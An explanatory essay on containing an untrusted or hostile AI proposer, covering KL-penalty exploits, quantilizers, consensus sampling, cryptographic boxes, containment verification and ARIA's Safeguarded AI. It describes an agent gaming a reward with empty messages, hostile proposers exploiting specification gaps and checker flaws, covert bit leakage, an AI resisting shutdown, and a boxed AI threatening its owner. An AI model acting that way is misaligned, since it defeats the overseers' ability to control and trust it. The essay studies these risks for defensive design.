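Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this safeguard becomes unreliable when the base policy is learned by imitating people the designers trust. A careful imitator has to leave some probability for actions those people would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. Suppose the engineer would never move the valve 19 times in a day, but a program trained on the engineer's records gives this a probability of one in 2,000. A policy that copies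 the program exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the engineer.

Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every program that might describe the engineer and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each program has a variant that behaves identically until some simple event first happens and then maximises the flawed score. If the change takes Δ extra bits of code, the variant has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The engineer's records fit both equally well, because the event has never happened. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises the score therefore has a divergence of only about Δ bits from the imitator, however safe the engineer is.

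More records help very little. They can make an event familiar, but as they accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

No computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a student's replies. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (short pieces of text).

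With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence scored well. The first few empty messages used much of the budget, but later ones used almost none because Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

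The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem, which relies on score-maximising behaviour being simple to describe. Silence is simple, but for reasons unrelated to its high score. The experiment does show that an agent can switch into a pattern that real teachers would hardly ever follow, and use its divergence budget only once, to make the switch. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were at least as frequent, so a small average divergence per token is little reassurance.

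The same weakness affects a checker that draws from a learned imitation. The factor 1/P then multiplies the imitator's level of harm, which may be much higher than the engineer's. Four days of draws for the tank add up to 22 nats, more than the larger budget in the experiment.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every sufficiently plausible model of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put the chance of 19 valve movements at 1%, 0.2% and zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help. As long as one of the models is correct, a system that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the trusted person. Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to compute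 a good approximation of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a small collection of models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

Even a perfect version would restrict the agent to actions the trusted person might take. Cohen and colleagues expect this to allow performance somewhat above human level, but below the best that a strong search could find.

### What experiments have found

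Carey's early tests used three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In one, a jointed robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned. Agents that maximised the score exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and quantilizers outperformed them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

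Carey's quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. This leaves little data when q is small, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded games in the pinball task is about four games. One writer, in a comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

Later work selects from a model's outputs instead of training the model. A common method, best-of-N, draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Each response has N chances to come up, so it becomes at most N times as likely as before, and the bound on harm weakens as N grows. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the method can get worse with more draws. If the typical error of the score is ε, the loss can grow in proportion to √N × ε. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.01, and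 ignoring constant factors, this comes to 0.1 for 100 draws and 1 for 10,000.

The alternative to best-of-N accepts each draw with a probability that rises with its score above a cutoff. A separate setting, β, limits any response to roughly 1/β times its original probability, however many draws are made. The method resembles a quantilizer, except that the chance of acceptance rises gradually instead of jumping at the cutoff. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the alternative did not show this decline.

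Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on every method of this kind. If one in 256 of the base model's responses is good and ε is 0.01, every method has a case where it falls at least 0.04 short of a random good response. The shortfall grows as good responses become rarer. Their guarantees also depend on ε, and *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) notes that earlier theory takes the accuracy of the score as given and doesn't address how to learn a good score from limited data. For a formal goal, ε would include the effects of the specification gap, which the designers don't know.

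If designers could make the score itself conservative, they might not need to keep the policy close to a base policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, a 2025 study of language models, compared training with and without a KL penalty.

The penalty improved the results considerably with an ordinary learned score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* reports better results without the penalty when the score is trained to be pessimistic, even though the model moved far from its starting point. A formal goal that omits a pipe is the opposite of pessimistic, because it gives a perfect score to schedules that cause damage.

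#### Several base distributions, some of them unsafe

Designers may have several candidate base distributions without knowing which to trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a way to combine k models when at least s of them are safe. The program picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It then asks every model how likely it was to produce that output, and accepts with probability

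(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

The sampler abstains after R rejected draws. An output that only one model would produce almost never passes. The risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The unsafe models can send at most log₂(R + 1) bits through each output.

Kalai and colleagues tested this with three sources of images, one of which hid a 67-bit number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one over 30 prompts, though with so few prompts the true rate could still be as high as 12%. The other two sources, both safe, were the same model, so by the formula half of all draws should pass.

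| Maximum draws R | Abstentions predicted | Abstentions observed | Most bits leaked per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 23% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 2 |
| 4 | 6% | 0% | 2.3 |

Models trained by different developers may agree far less. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between safe language models can shrink exponentially with output length, in which case the program nearly always abstains. They expect more overlap for short, tightly specified answers. Leaks and risks also accumulate over repeated use.

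*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task. Never abstaining matters for a chatbot that must answer, but a proof-checking agent can treat an abstention like a missing proof and use its fallback.

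## Whether to assume the proposer is hostile

Safeguards against a hostile proposer have drawbacks even when the proposer is harmless. A high pass mark rejects some good actions, a limit on random draws sometimes forces the agent to use its fallback, and a controller that deletes every proof unread also deletes any explanation the proof contained. Designers who could trust the proposer would not need to accept these drawbacks.

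The argument for assuming the proposer is hostile, despite the drawbacks, has three premises. Nobody can inspect the proposer's aims well enough to rely on them. A guarantee that covers every possible proposal holds whatever those aims are. And a strong search that is indifferent to the outcome can find the same loopholes as a hostile one, so the safeguards are worth having even if the proposer has no aims.

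### Whether anyone can inspect the proposer's aims

Moon and Varshney (2026) argue in *Containment Verification* that most safety methods depend on properties of an AI that nobody can formally verify. They cite models whose hidden harmful behaviour survived standard safety training, written reasoning that did not reflect how a model reached its answer, and defensive protocols that made attacks succeed less often but did not stop them all.

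These findings rule out proving that a model is harmless, but designers can still gather evidence. Testers can try to provoke the model into misbehaving, and good results could reasonably persuade designers that it is probably harmless. However, a hostile proposer that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

Readers of Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), a post about confining a hostile AI, disagreed about whether to treat an AI with unknown motives as hostile. One asked whether the objections to the scheme still applied if nobody knew whether the AI was friendly. Another answered that AIs with unknown motives are "known to be hostile from a human perspective", citing the argument that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and resist control. The first reader had meant an AI that people had designed to be friendly but had not proved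 friendly. A third suggested assuming that such an AI has an 80% chance of being friendly.

In the water-tank example, that would not be nearly enough. A friendly proposer that knows nothing about the omitted pipe might damage it one day in 512, while a hostile one would do so every day. The chance of damage each day is then

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/512 ≈ 20%

To get this chance down to 1% through trust alone, the designers would have to be more than 99% sure that the proposer was friendly. If they added the pipe to the model instead, the chance would be zero whether or not the proposer was friendly. Uncertainty about the proposer's aims therefore matters most when the formal goal has a serious gap.

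### A guarantee for every possible proposal

Containment verification shows how a guarantee can hold regardless of the proposer's aims. Moon and Varshney verify the agentic framework, the software that carries out an AI model's commands, such as reading a file or calling another program. They don't verify the model itself. The designers prove once, in advance, that the framework obeys a policy whatever commands it receives, so the model doesn't submit proofs. The proof represents the model as a procedure with no contents that might return any command of the permitted type.

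Suppose the water tank has an inlet valve and a drain valve, and the policy forbids having both open at once. That leaves three allowed states: both valves shut, only the inlet open, or only the drain open. The model can give four commands, to open or shut either valve. The framework ignores a command to open one valve while the other is open, and obeys every other command. There are 12 combinations of allowed state and command, and each leads to an allowed state. If the tank starts in an allowed state, no sequence of commands can open both valves at once, however long or cleverly chosen.

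The general theorem uses a simple and a detailed description of the framework. The designers first prove that the simple version obeys its policy for every sequence of commands. They then prove that each step of the detailed version matches a step of the simple version under the same command, and is safe whenever that simple step is. Every run of the detailed version is therefore safe too.

The proof does not depend on trusting the model, its training or how it chooses commands, but the designers still have to trust several other things.

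| What the designers still trust | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The policy | It omits something the designers care about |
| The rules that match the detailed version to the simple one | They match a harmful event to a harmless one |
| The assumption that every outside effect passes through the framework | The model finds another route, such as a flaw in the operating system |
| The code that turns the model's output into a command | It passes on something that is not a permitted command |
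| The verifier and compiler for Dafny, the language of the proofs | They accept a false proof or translate the program wrongly |

The policy is a formal goal, so it can have a specification gap. In one of Moon and Varshney's experiments, the AI that wrote the specification left blank a field that a safety property referred to, which made the property vacuously true. The specification passed the verifier and three other quality tests, but nothing monitored the behaviour that the property should have restricted.

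A hostile proposer can still choose among the actions the checker permits. The framework that Moon and Varshney verified lets a model read files only within its workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Within those limits, a hostile model can choose which files to read and do whatever harm the approved tools allow. If one of those tools runs arbitrary commands, the guarantee is worth little. Moon and Varshney also exclude deception and manipulation from the guarantee, because detecting them requires interpreting what the model's output means.

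Unlike a scheme that covers every command, one that relies on rewards and punishments needs a theory of the proposer's aims. Christiano's question procedure failed for this reason. In a comment below *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky noted that the procedure assumed designers could already give an AI a goal that stayed fixed while the AI rewrote itself. He called what people could do with that ability "a whole different topic" from boxing an AI.

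### Indifferent and hostile searches

Lean provers have returned valid proofs of flawed statements without any sign that they preferred the flaws. Designers therefore can't dismiss a loophole just because nobody would want to exploit it. But even if an indifferent search and a hostile one can find the same loopholes, they may return different ones.

A search that isn't aimed at causing harm and stops at its first proof will tend to find a loophole with a short proof, which might only waste some water. A hostile proposer would keep looking for a schedule that destroyed the pump, even if the proof was longer, and could save that schedule for a day when the town needed the pump most.

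A check that withstands a hostile prover's search will also withstand an indifferent prover's. A commenter called DSimon argued similarly, in defence of Christiano's genies, that a safe way to get information from a malevolent genie would nearly provide a safe way to get it from one whose friendliness is uncertain. The reverse isn't true, so a long record of harmless results from an indifferent prover is weak evidence that the check would stop a hostile one.

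Rare errors in the checker matter more if the proposer is searching for them. A commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* warned that any false positive is dangerous when a superhuman mind is looking for "pathologically bad cases". Suppose a test wrongly accepts one bad design in a billion. An engineer who submits a few hundred designs will probably never have a bad one accepted, but an AI that can examine a trillion bad designs will find about 1,000 that pass. False negatives are much less serious because they only waste good designs.

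### The non-adversarial principle

One argument against assuming the proposer is hostile is that the assumption might lead people to build an AI that is in conflict with its operators. Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle is that an advanced AI's design should never create such a conflict. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* gives the example of an AI that isn't ready to use the internet. Its designers should first aim to build it so that it wouldn't try to do anything online even if it had access. They may also disconnect it, but their plan shouldn't depend on that.

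The argument is that designers are responsible for every computation they run, including those of a program that rewrites itself. If a program is searching for ways to harm them, running it was a mistake even if the search finds nothing. The designers are also betting that they have thought of every kind of strategy the search might consider. Arbital gives the example of an AI that sends mobile-phone signals by controlling how its computer accesses memory, but notes that people have already imagined any example they can write down.

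The principle allows for barriers as a fallback. Nuclear power stations have containment shells in case the core melts down, but their operators don't allow a meltdown just because they expect the shell to hold. If an AI that people believed to be safe tried to escape, they should be astonished and look for the assumption that had failed.

For a proof-checking agent, this means the checker should be a second line of defence. A proposer told to find any action that passes searches the whole accepted set, including the specification gap. This search can violate the principle even if the proposer has no hostile aims, because harmful actions that pass count as successes.

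Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem, so the principle doesn't yet offer designers a working alternative to a strong check. Arbital would rather direct an AI towards the right action, or keep it from thinking about a dangerous subject at all, than oppose what it tries to do. But a search for ways to do something useful tends to include searches that designers don't want. An AI that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. If its designers make it want to have a shutdown button, it may still want nobody to press the button. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want to press it, it may try to change what people want. If they make it want to shut down when someone presses the button, it may first build another agent to fetch the coffee.

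Running a hostile AI could also cause harm that no check on its output would prevent. A reader of Christiano's post imagined an AI that creates humanlike minds inside its box and tortures them until the owner lets the AI out. The AI wouldn't have to send this threat, because the owner could predict it. The reader asked what advantage the box had over not running the program.

### The exchange on cryptographic boxes

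Christiano's box relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program in encrypted form and produce encrypted output. Without the secret key, an observer learns nothing about the computation except the length of the program. The owner runs a hostile AI called Hal under encryption, lets it write the code of one new AI, and then destroys Hal. A simple program, the arbiter, tests under encryption whether the new AI is certifiably friendly, meaning that an automatic procedure can verify that it will behave well. The owner decrypts the one-bit result. If the AI passes, the owner runs it in encrypted form and decrypts only its output.

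Christiano argues by contradiction that the box is secure. If Hal could affect the outside world in a detectable way, an observer could distinguish the encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. The argument depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem, but not on Hal's aims.

The box would also be slow. Christiano guessed in 2010 that the encryption methods of the time would make a program a couple of billion times slower, though he hoped future methods might reduce this to 100 times. *FHE can't save us* (2024) estimates that programs would run 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower. An hour of ordinary computing would then take between six weeks and 114 years.

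Yudkowsky objected to the test for friendliness. He thought it very unlikely that people would ever be able to build a hostile superintelligence and verify a mind it had built, yet be unable to build a friendly AI directly. The proofs he had in mind would show that an AI preserves its programmers' intentions each time it modifies itself. That AI would start out fairly simple, with relatively trustworthy programmers, and then modify itself a billion times. He expected verifying a finished mind from a hostile source to require much stronger techniques.

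If every version of an AI provably keeps the goals of the one before, the billionth version has the goals of the first. This is what the designers need if the first version has good goals, but if a hostile AI wrote the first version, the same proof shows that its bad goals will last. To judge a finished AI, the designers also need a formal definition of good goals.

Christiano replied that people were very unlikely to be able to build a friendly AI before a hostile one. He added that he and Yudkowsky could both be right, "and then we are in trouble". He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would then need only a formal language that could express friendliness and in which the superintelligence could find a proof. He conceded that this might be as hard as the original problem, because even stating what friendliness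 means is incredibly difficult.

He also replied that any theory capable of proving some AI friendly would provide a test for at least a restricted class of programs. A commenter illustrated this with Yudkowsky's own approach. A hostile AI could submit a program along with a proof that it comes from a known friendly program through a series of changes that preserve friendliness. But the designers would need a friendly program to start from, and the hostile AI could choose the worst result those changes allow. Yudkowsky had said that the programmers' good intentions would still be needed for everything the proofs didn't cover.

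Other readers disagreed about whether a test for friendliness could come before a friendly AI. One argued that anyone who understood friendliness well enough to test for it could probably build it, and compared the test to spacesuits for horses, which nobody made because by the time people could reach the Moon, they could also build electric rovers. Another replied that Yudkowsky considered friendliness much harder to achieve than intelligence, and asked why certifying a solution should be no easier than finding one.

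Christiano agreed that the friendliness test was the weak point of his scheme. He also didn't expect the confinement to last, for social rather than mathematical reasons. He thought people would almost certainly let the boxed AI out if it did productive work for society, even if it never said anything.

A more modest suggestion was to give the AI only subproblems that have a secure proof procedure, rather than ask it for an entire mind. Another commenter expected such subproblems to be rare. They now look more common than that, since AI provers have worked on hundreds of open mathematical problems and on the security of more than a hundred software libraries. For those tasks, people can state the goal formally without defining friendliness.

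### Omohundro's case for using untrusted AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building AI that provably satisfies human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme scepticism about claims that such methods will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats.

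In comments on LessWrong, Omohundro defends using powerful, untrusted AIs that run in untrusted data centres and countries. People would specify each task precisely and accept only solutions with a checked proof, and could then build reliable software, hardware and social protocols. Omohundro calls the method's importance "immense", partly because ordinary testing offers little protection against an adversary that looks for the rare inputs testers missed.

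Under the proposal, a biosafety board would list safe DNA sequences, and proofs would ensure that a DNA synthesis machine could make nothing else. This goal is easy to state formally because a sequence is either on the list or not. The board, rather than the formal methods, would decide which sequences are safe, so the proposal is less ambitious than some critics assume. A hostile AI could still order any combination of listed sequences, so the board would have to consider what someone could make by joining them.

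*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, objects that this kind of approach only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. The talk suggests spending the time on identifying specific threats and how they might arise. Omohundro accepts that proofs about physical systems rest on assumptions about physics, and that people would have to watch for powerful AIs that could violate those assumptions.

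Omohundro also argues that the approach is unavoidable, because Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any safety property a system has must have a formal proof. This overstates the theorem, which guarantees a proof only for what is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. A property of one particular system may not follow from the chosen axioms, and because of the incompleteness theorem, no choice of axioms removes this problem entirely. A missing proof is therefore a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

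### Worst-case checks and acceptable proposers

Much of this disagreement combines two claims. One is that the check should hold even against the worst thing a proposer could submit. The other is that it is acceptable to run a proposer that is likely to submit it. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

Lysandre Terrisse assumes the proposer is hostile. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) describes Terrisse's project to develop the world's safest cryptographic box. But Terrisse would not approve of running a superintelligence in one, even if nobody intended to decrypt any of its output. If a team is going to run a superintelligence anyway, Terrisse thinks a box with no output is better than no box.

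| | Should the check hold in the worst case? | Is it acceptable to run a proposer that may well be hostile? |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Yes | Yes, for precisely specified tasks |
| Christiano in 2010 | Yes | Yes, in an encrypted box with a strict filter |
| Arbital | Barriers are worth having as a fallback | No |
| Terrisse | Yes | No, if it is a superintelligence |
| Moon and Varshney | Yes | They don't settle this, but advise combining containment with alignment methods |

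The risk depends both on how likely the proposer is to be hostile and on how likely the check is to have a flaw that a hostile proposer could exploit. Suppose the chance of such a flaw is 5%. If the proposer is 90% likely to be hostile, the chance of disaster is 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%. If it is 1% likely to be hostile, the chance is 0.05%. A check with a 0.5% chance of a flaw would reduce either risk tenfold. But if designers responded to the better check by running a proposer that was ten times as likely to be hostile, they would be no safer than before. It would be the same mistake to run a nuclear reactor less carefully because it has a containment shell.

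The calculation treats the check's flaws and the proposer's hostility as independent, which they may not be. If the proposer helped write the formal goal, its hostility would also make a flaw more likely. A discussion of Christiano's arbiters raised a similar problem. One commenter suggested combining two arbiters, each with a 50% chance of an exploitable flaw, so that an AI would have only a 25% chance of being able to fool both. Another doubted that anyone could know the two chances were independent.

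Whether to run a risky proposer also depends on the alternative. If designers can wait for a more trustworthy one, even a small risk may be hard to justify. Christiano expected hostile AI to arrive before trustworthy AI, in which case somebody might run it with or without a box. He thought running it in a box was no worse than having its code exist.

### What this means for open-ended goals

Designers can sometimes specify everything they want from a narrow task. If they ask for the prime factors of a number, a hostile proposer can only supply them or refuse. An open-ended goal, such as managing a city's water supply well for ten years, involves public health, costs, rivers and many other things. A hostile proposer can exploit anything the formal specification omits, and it has more valid plans to choose from than in a narrow task.

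Omohundro would handle such goals with an AI that has no goals of its own, accepts only formal problem specifications, and returns solutions with proofs. On this view, such an AI could solve any problem people want solved. This is plausible for parts of the water problem, such as designing a dam that withstands a flood of a given size. It is less plausible for deciding how much water to leave in the river, where most of the difficulty is working out what people want. People would have to divide the larger goal into formal problems themselves, and a hostile AI could influence that work by choosing which valid designs to offer and which problems to leave unsolved.

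A containment framework that allows only a few commands can give a strong guarantee, but managing a city's water may require hiring people, negotiating contracts and writing software. Each command added for such tasks gives a hostile model more ways to do harm without violating the policy.

Under the non-adversarial principle, the AI would look for plans that serve people's intentions, with formal limits as a fallback. The limits could then be fairly crude, such as a maximum rate of release from the dam, because the designers wouldn't expect the AI to look for the worst plan within them. But safety would then depend mostly on a kind of AI that nobody yet knows how to build reliably.

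Arbital describes a related test, which an AI passes if it would not cause disaster after suddenly becoming all-powerful and all-knowing. In a proof-checking agent, an all-knowing proposer could find a proof for every action in the accepted set. The agent passes only if none of those actions would be disastrous, or if the proposer would never choose a disastrous one.

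## The proposer's remaining freedom in guaranteed-safe AI and Safeguarded AI

Several research programmes try to make every accepted action safe, so that designers could use a powerful AI without knowing its aims. The broadest is guaranteed safe AI, a family of methods that Dalrymple and colleagues defined in 2024. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a related programme called Safeguarded AI. A third line of work, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, replaces proofs with cautious estimates of harm.

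### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

A guaranteed-safe system combines an AI with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the AI or one of its outputs meets the specification if the world model is right. In the suggester-verifier design, the definition of EU contains the world model, the target theorem is the specification, and the checker is the verifier.

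The verifier can supply a formal proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as it gets more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and a proof short enough for people to check themselves at level 10. They think strong guarantees require at least level 8, where designers know how much of the system's possible behaviour a finite run has left unexamined.

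The framework does not depend on how developers built the AI or whether anyone can interpret it. As a precaution, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that developers could train a proof-searching AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world and could hardly aim to damage something like a pipe. This precaution suits pure mathematics better than the water tank, because there the proposer has to read a model of the tank before it can plan anything.

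### How accurate the specification has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues expect designers to use proxies for complicated ideas such as harm, and warn that Goodhart's law applies to these proxies. A specification may therefore have to be highly accurate if the AI is good at optimising or planning, even though its bounded score is meant to reduce optimisation pressure.

One remedy is a conservative specification, which forbids some safe actions to be sure of forbidding the unsafe ones. Suppose the tank's designers don't know what damages pipes, but the engineer never moved the valve more than three times a day and never had a burst. Besides the target theorem, they could require at most three movements a day. If a movement is any change between one 72-minute period and the next, only 2,320 of the 1,048,576 schedules qualify. This removes every schedule that does its damage through frequent movement,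 without anyone having to model the pipe. It doesn't remove a schedule that opens the valve once and leaves it open until the cellar floods. It may also leave the proposer with up to 11 bits of choice, so a rule can close much of the specification gap but reduce residual choice only modestly.

Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing it as a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, an approach computer scientists call nondeterminism. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every possibility.

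Suppose the tank holds 6 units of water, its level must end the day between 2 and 9, and households may use anything from 1 to 5 units. Letting in 1, 2, 3 or 4 units is safe in every case. The proposer can't exploit a mistaken forecast of water use, because the proof doesn't use a forecast. But if the designers widen the range of household use to between 0 and 8 units, no action passes and the agent uses its fallback, because a day with no use requires letting in at most 3 units and a day with 8 units of use requires at least 4.

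The range also has to allow for the agent's own influence on people. If a rumour of a shortage could make households use 9 units, a range that ends at 8 is wrong whenever the agent can start such a rumour. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar problem with self-driving cars. Other drivers may become more aggressive around these cars once they are used to them, and a safety record from before that change would no longer apply.

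Designers can also require an action to pass under several models or several specifications. A proposer then has to find an action that exploits a flaw in each. This helps if the flaws differ, but five models built from the same site plan may all omit the same pipe. For models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues would also require the system to stay within the conditions where the theory is known to be accurate. That addresses extremal Goodhart directly if the designers know where those conditions end.

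### A small model error under selection

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. Suppose designers have reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a policy meets the specification for n steps in the model. They should then believe that the policy will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 0.905.

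Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the limit of ε holds at each step whatever happened before. If errors at different steps are related in some unknown way, adding up the risks still shows that the probability of no error is at least 1 − nε, or 0.900. The relationship between steps therefore hardly matters here compared with whether the chance of an error depends on what the proposer does.

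If ε is a limit for every action in every situation, the calculation holds even for a hostile proposer. But comparing a model with past records, a natural way to estimate its accuracy, gives an average over familiar actions. Suppose the agent has 1,000 actions to choose from at each step and the model is wrong about one of them. A random choice hits the error with probability 0.001, so the figure of 0.905 is right. A proposer that knows about the error can exploit it at the first step, and the guarantee no longer holds. The table shows the effect of weaker selection.

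| Selection towards model errors | Chance of an error at each step | Minimum chance of staying safe for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.905 |
| 1 bit | 0.002 | 0.819 |
| 3.3 bits | 0.01 | 0.366 |
| 6.6 bits | 0.1 | 0.00003 |

Dalrymple and colleagues don't specify which kind of limit they mean. They advise designers to assume that conditions will shift, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. This is a reason not to rely on an average over past records.

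They also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. Designers could also require the system to pass verification again after a fixed period of deployment. For the tank, monitoring would catch a model that predicts the wrong water level. It would miss the eight harmful schedules until the pipe burst, unless a sensor happened to measure the pipe.

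### Dickson's critique and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that world models can support strong guarantees. Formal verification works on fully specified rules and symbols, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions, which is very difficult to obtain. Dickson notes that engineers have understood such limits for decades and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification for AI mostly dismiss them.

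Dalrymple and colleagues had already conceded part of this. Whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody could deduce from physics alone, so they have to come from observation. They had also answered the general objection that the world is too complex to model, replying that a world model can include its own uncertainty and that any other approach to AI safety also relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model makes explicit. They add that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and argue that if an AI can do that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

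This last argument shows that somebody could have an accurate model, but not that the designers will. A proposer whose model includes the omitted pipe is dangerous because its model is better than the designers' model. The designers could use the proposer to improve their model, but then an untrusted component would be helping to define the formal goal.

Omohundro, who co-authored the framework, agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He replied that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles, but that people will probably face much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and that AI will become much better at mathematics. The prediction about mathematics has held up well, but better theorem proving doesn't supply missing data about pipes or cells, so it answers only part of the critique.

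Another reader described a compromise from computer hardware, where engineers formally verify small parts of a design and test the whole with random inputs. Random testing, like other testing, reveals little about a proposer that searches for faults.

Another objection was that a hostile AI could act outside the verified infrastructure, for example by building its own in a hidden place. Omohundro accepted that this could be a huge problem. Omohundro envisions designs that would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and the period before that infrastructure exists would be the most dangerous.

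In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one of several methods, and his main objection is to papers that overclaim. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a mixture of methods. The two sides disagree mostly about how much of the world a strong guarantee can cover.

### Safeguarded AI's first thesis

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for ARIA's programme. The plan's central idea is a gatekeeper, an AI that works out what an autonomous agent would do in the real world and keeps the agent within agreed limits.

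Some frontier AI models would help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with specifications of safety and task success. Others would search for proofs that a controller keeps the probability of harm below a limit. A training process would turn a powerful AI model into a controller simple enough for such proofs to cover.

#### Certificates from black-box AI

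Dalrymple wanted to rely on black-box AI to find proofs. As in proof-carrying code, the AI would attach a certificate to each answer, and a formally verified checker would examine the certificate.

Because full proofs might be infeasible, Dalrymple also considered certificates that record a run of a randomised calculation. The checker would confirm that the calculation followed its rules and that its random numbers came from a verifiable public source.

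The requirement about random numbers removes some of the proposer's remaining freedom. Suppose a random test wrongly passes a bad controller one time in 1,000. A proposer that could choose the random numbers would need about 1,000 attempts to find a set that lets its bad controller pass. If the source publishes the numbers only after the proposer submits the controller, the controller has a 0.1% chance of passing. But if the proposer can submit 1,000 bad controllers, each tested with fresh random numbers, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

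#### Harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple's example specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Fallenstein and Soares also suggested "do nothing" as a fallback, but they compared total expected utility, whereas Dalrymple's specification depends on what happens to each person.

Suppose a storm will flood three houses if the tank's controller does nothing. Draining the tank would save them but flood a fourth. Draining has the higher expected utility, so it meets the target theorem, but it counts as harm under Dalrymple's specification because the people in the fourth house would otherwise have stayed dry. Letting the three houses flood does not count as harm, because they would also flood if the AI did nothing. A hostile proposer could therefore withhold help in every such storm and still satisfy the specification.

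Dalrymple and colleagues discuss another definition in an appendix to their framework, under which an action causes harm if its outcome is below some default level and another action would have led to a better one. If the default is a dry house, leaving the valve shut harms the people in the three houses, so the proposer can no longer withhold help freely. But draining still harms the people in the fourth house, so both actions count as harmful and the designers have to decide how much harm of each kind to permit.

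#### The main policy and its backup

Training would aim for a main policy that performs well in typical situations. A separate backup policy would give up some performance for stronger guarantees in a wider variety of situations, and the system would switch to it whenever verification of the main policy failed. A proposer that controls the main policy could trigger the backup by withholding a proof, which would reduce performance substantially unless the backup is nearly as good.

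Dalrymple also suggested shielding, in which the trainee never tries actions that the verifier would reject. This saves training time, but it can also concentrate the search on actions the verifier accepts, including any high-scoring ones in the specification gap.

### Version 2.0 of the thesis

ARIA later cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had planned to award £18m. The call for proposals had described a secure facility where frontier AI would stay contained while producing narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. This part of the programme came closest to running a strong, untrusted proposer behind a checker.

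ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that this progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can restrain only the AIs that people run behind it, so it offers less protection once anyone can run a powerful model without one.

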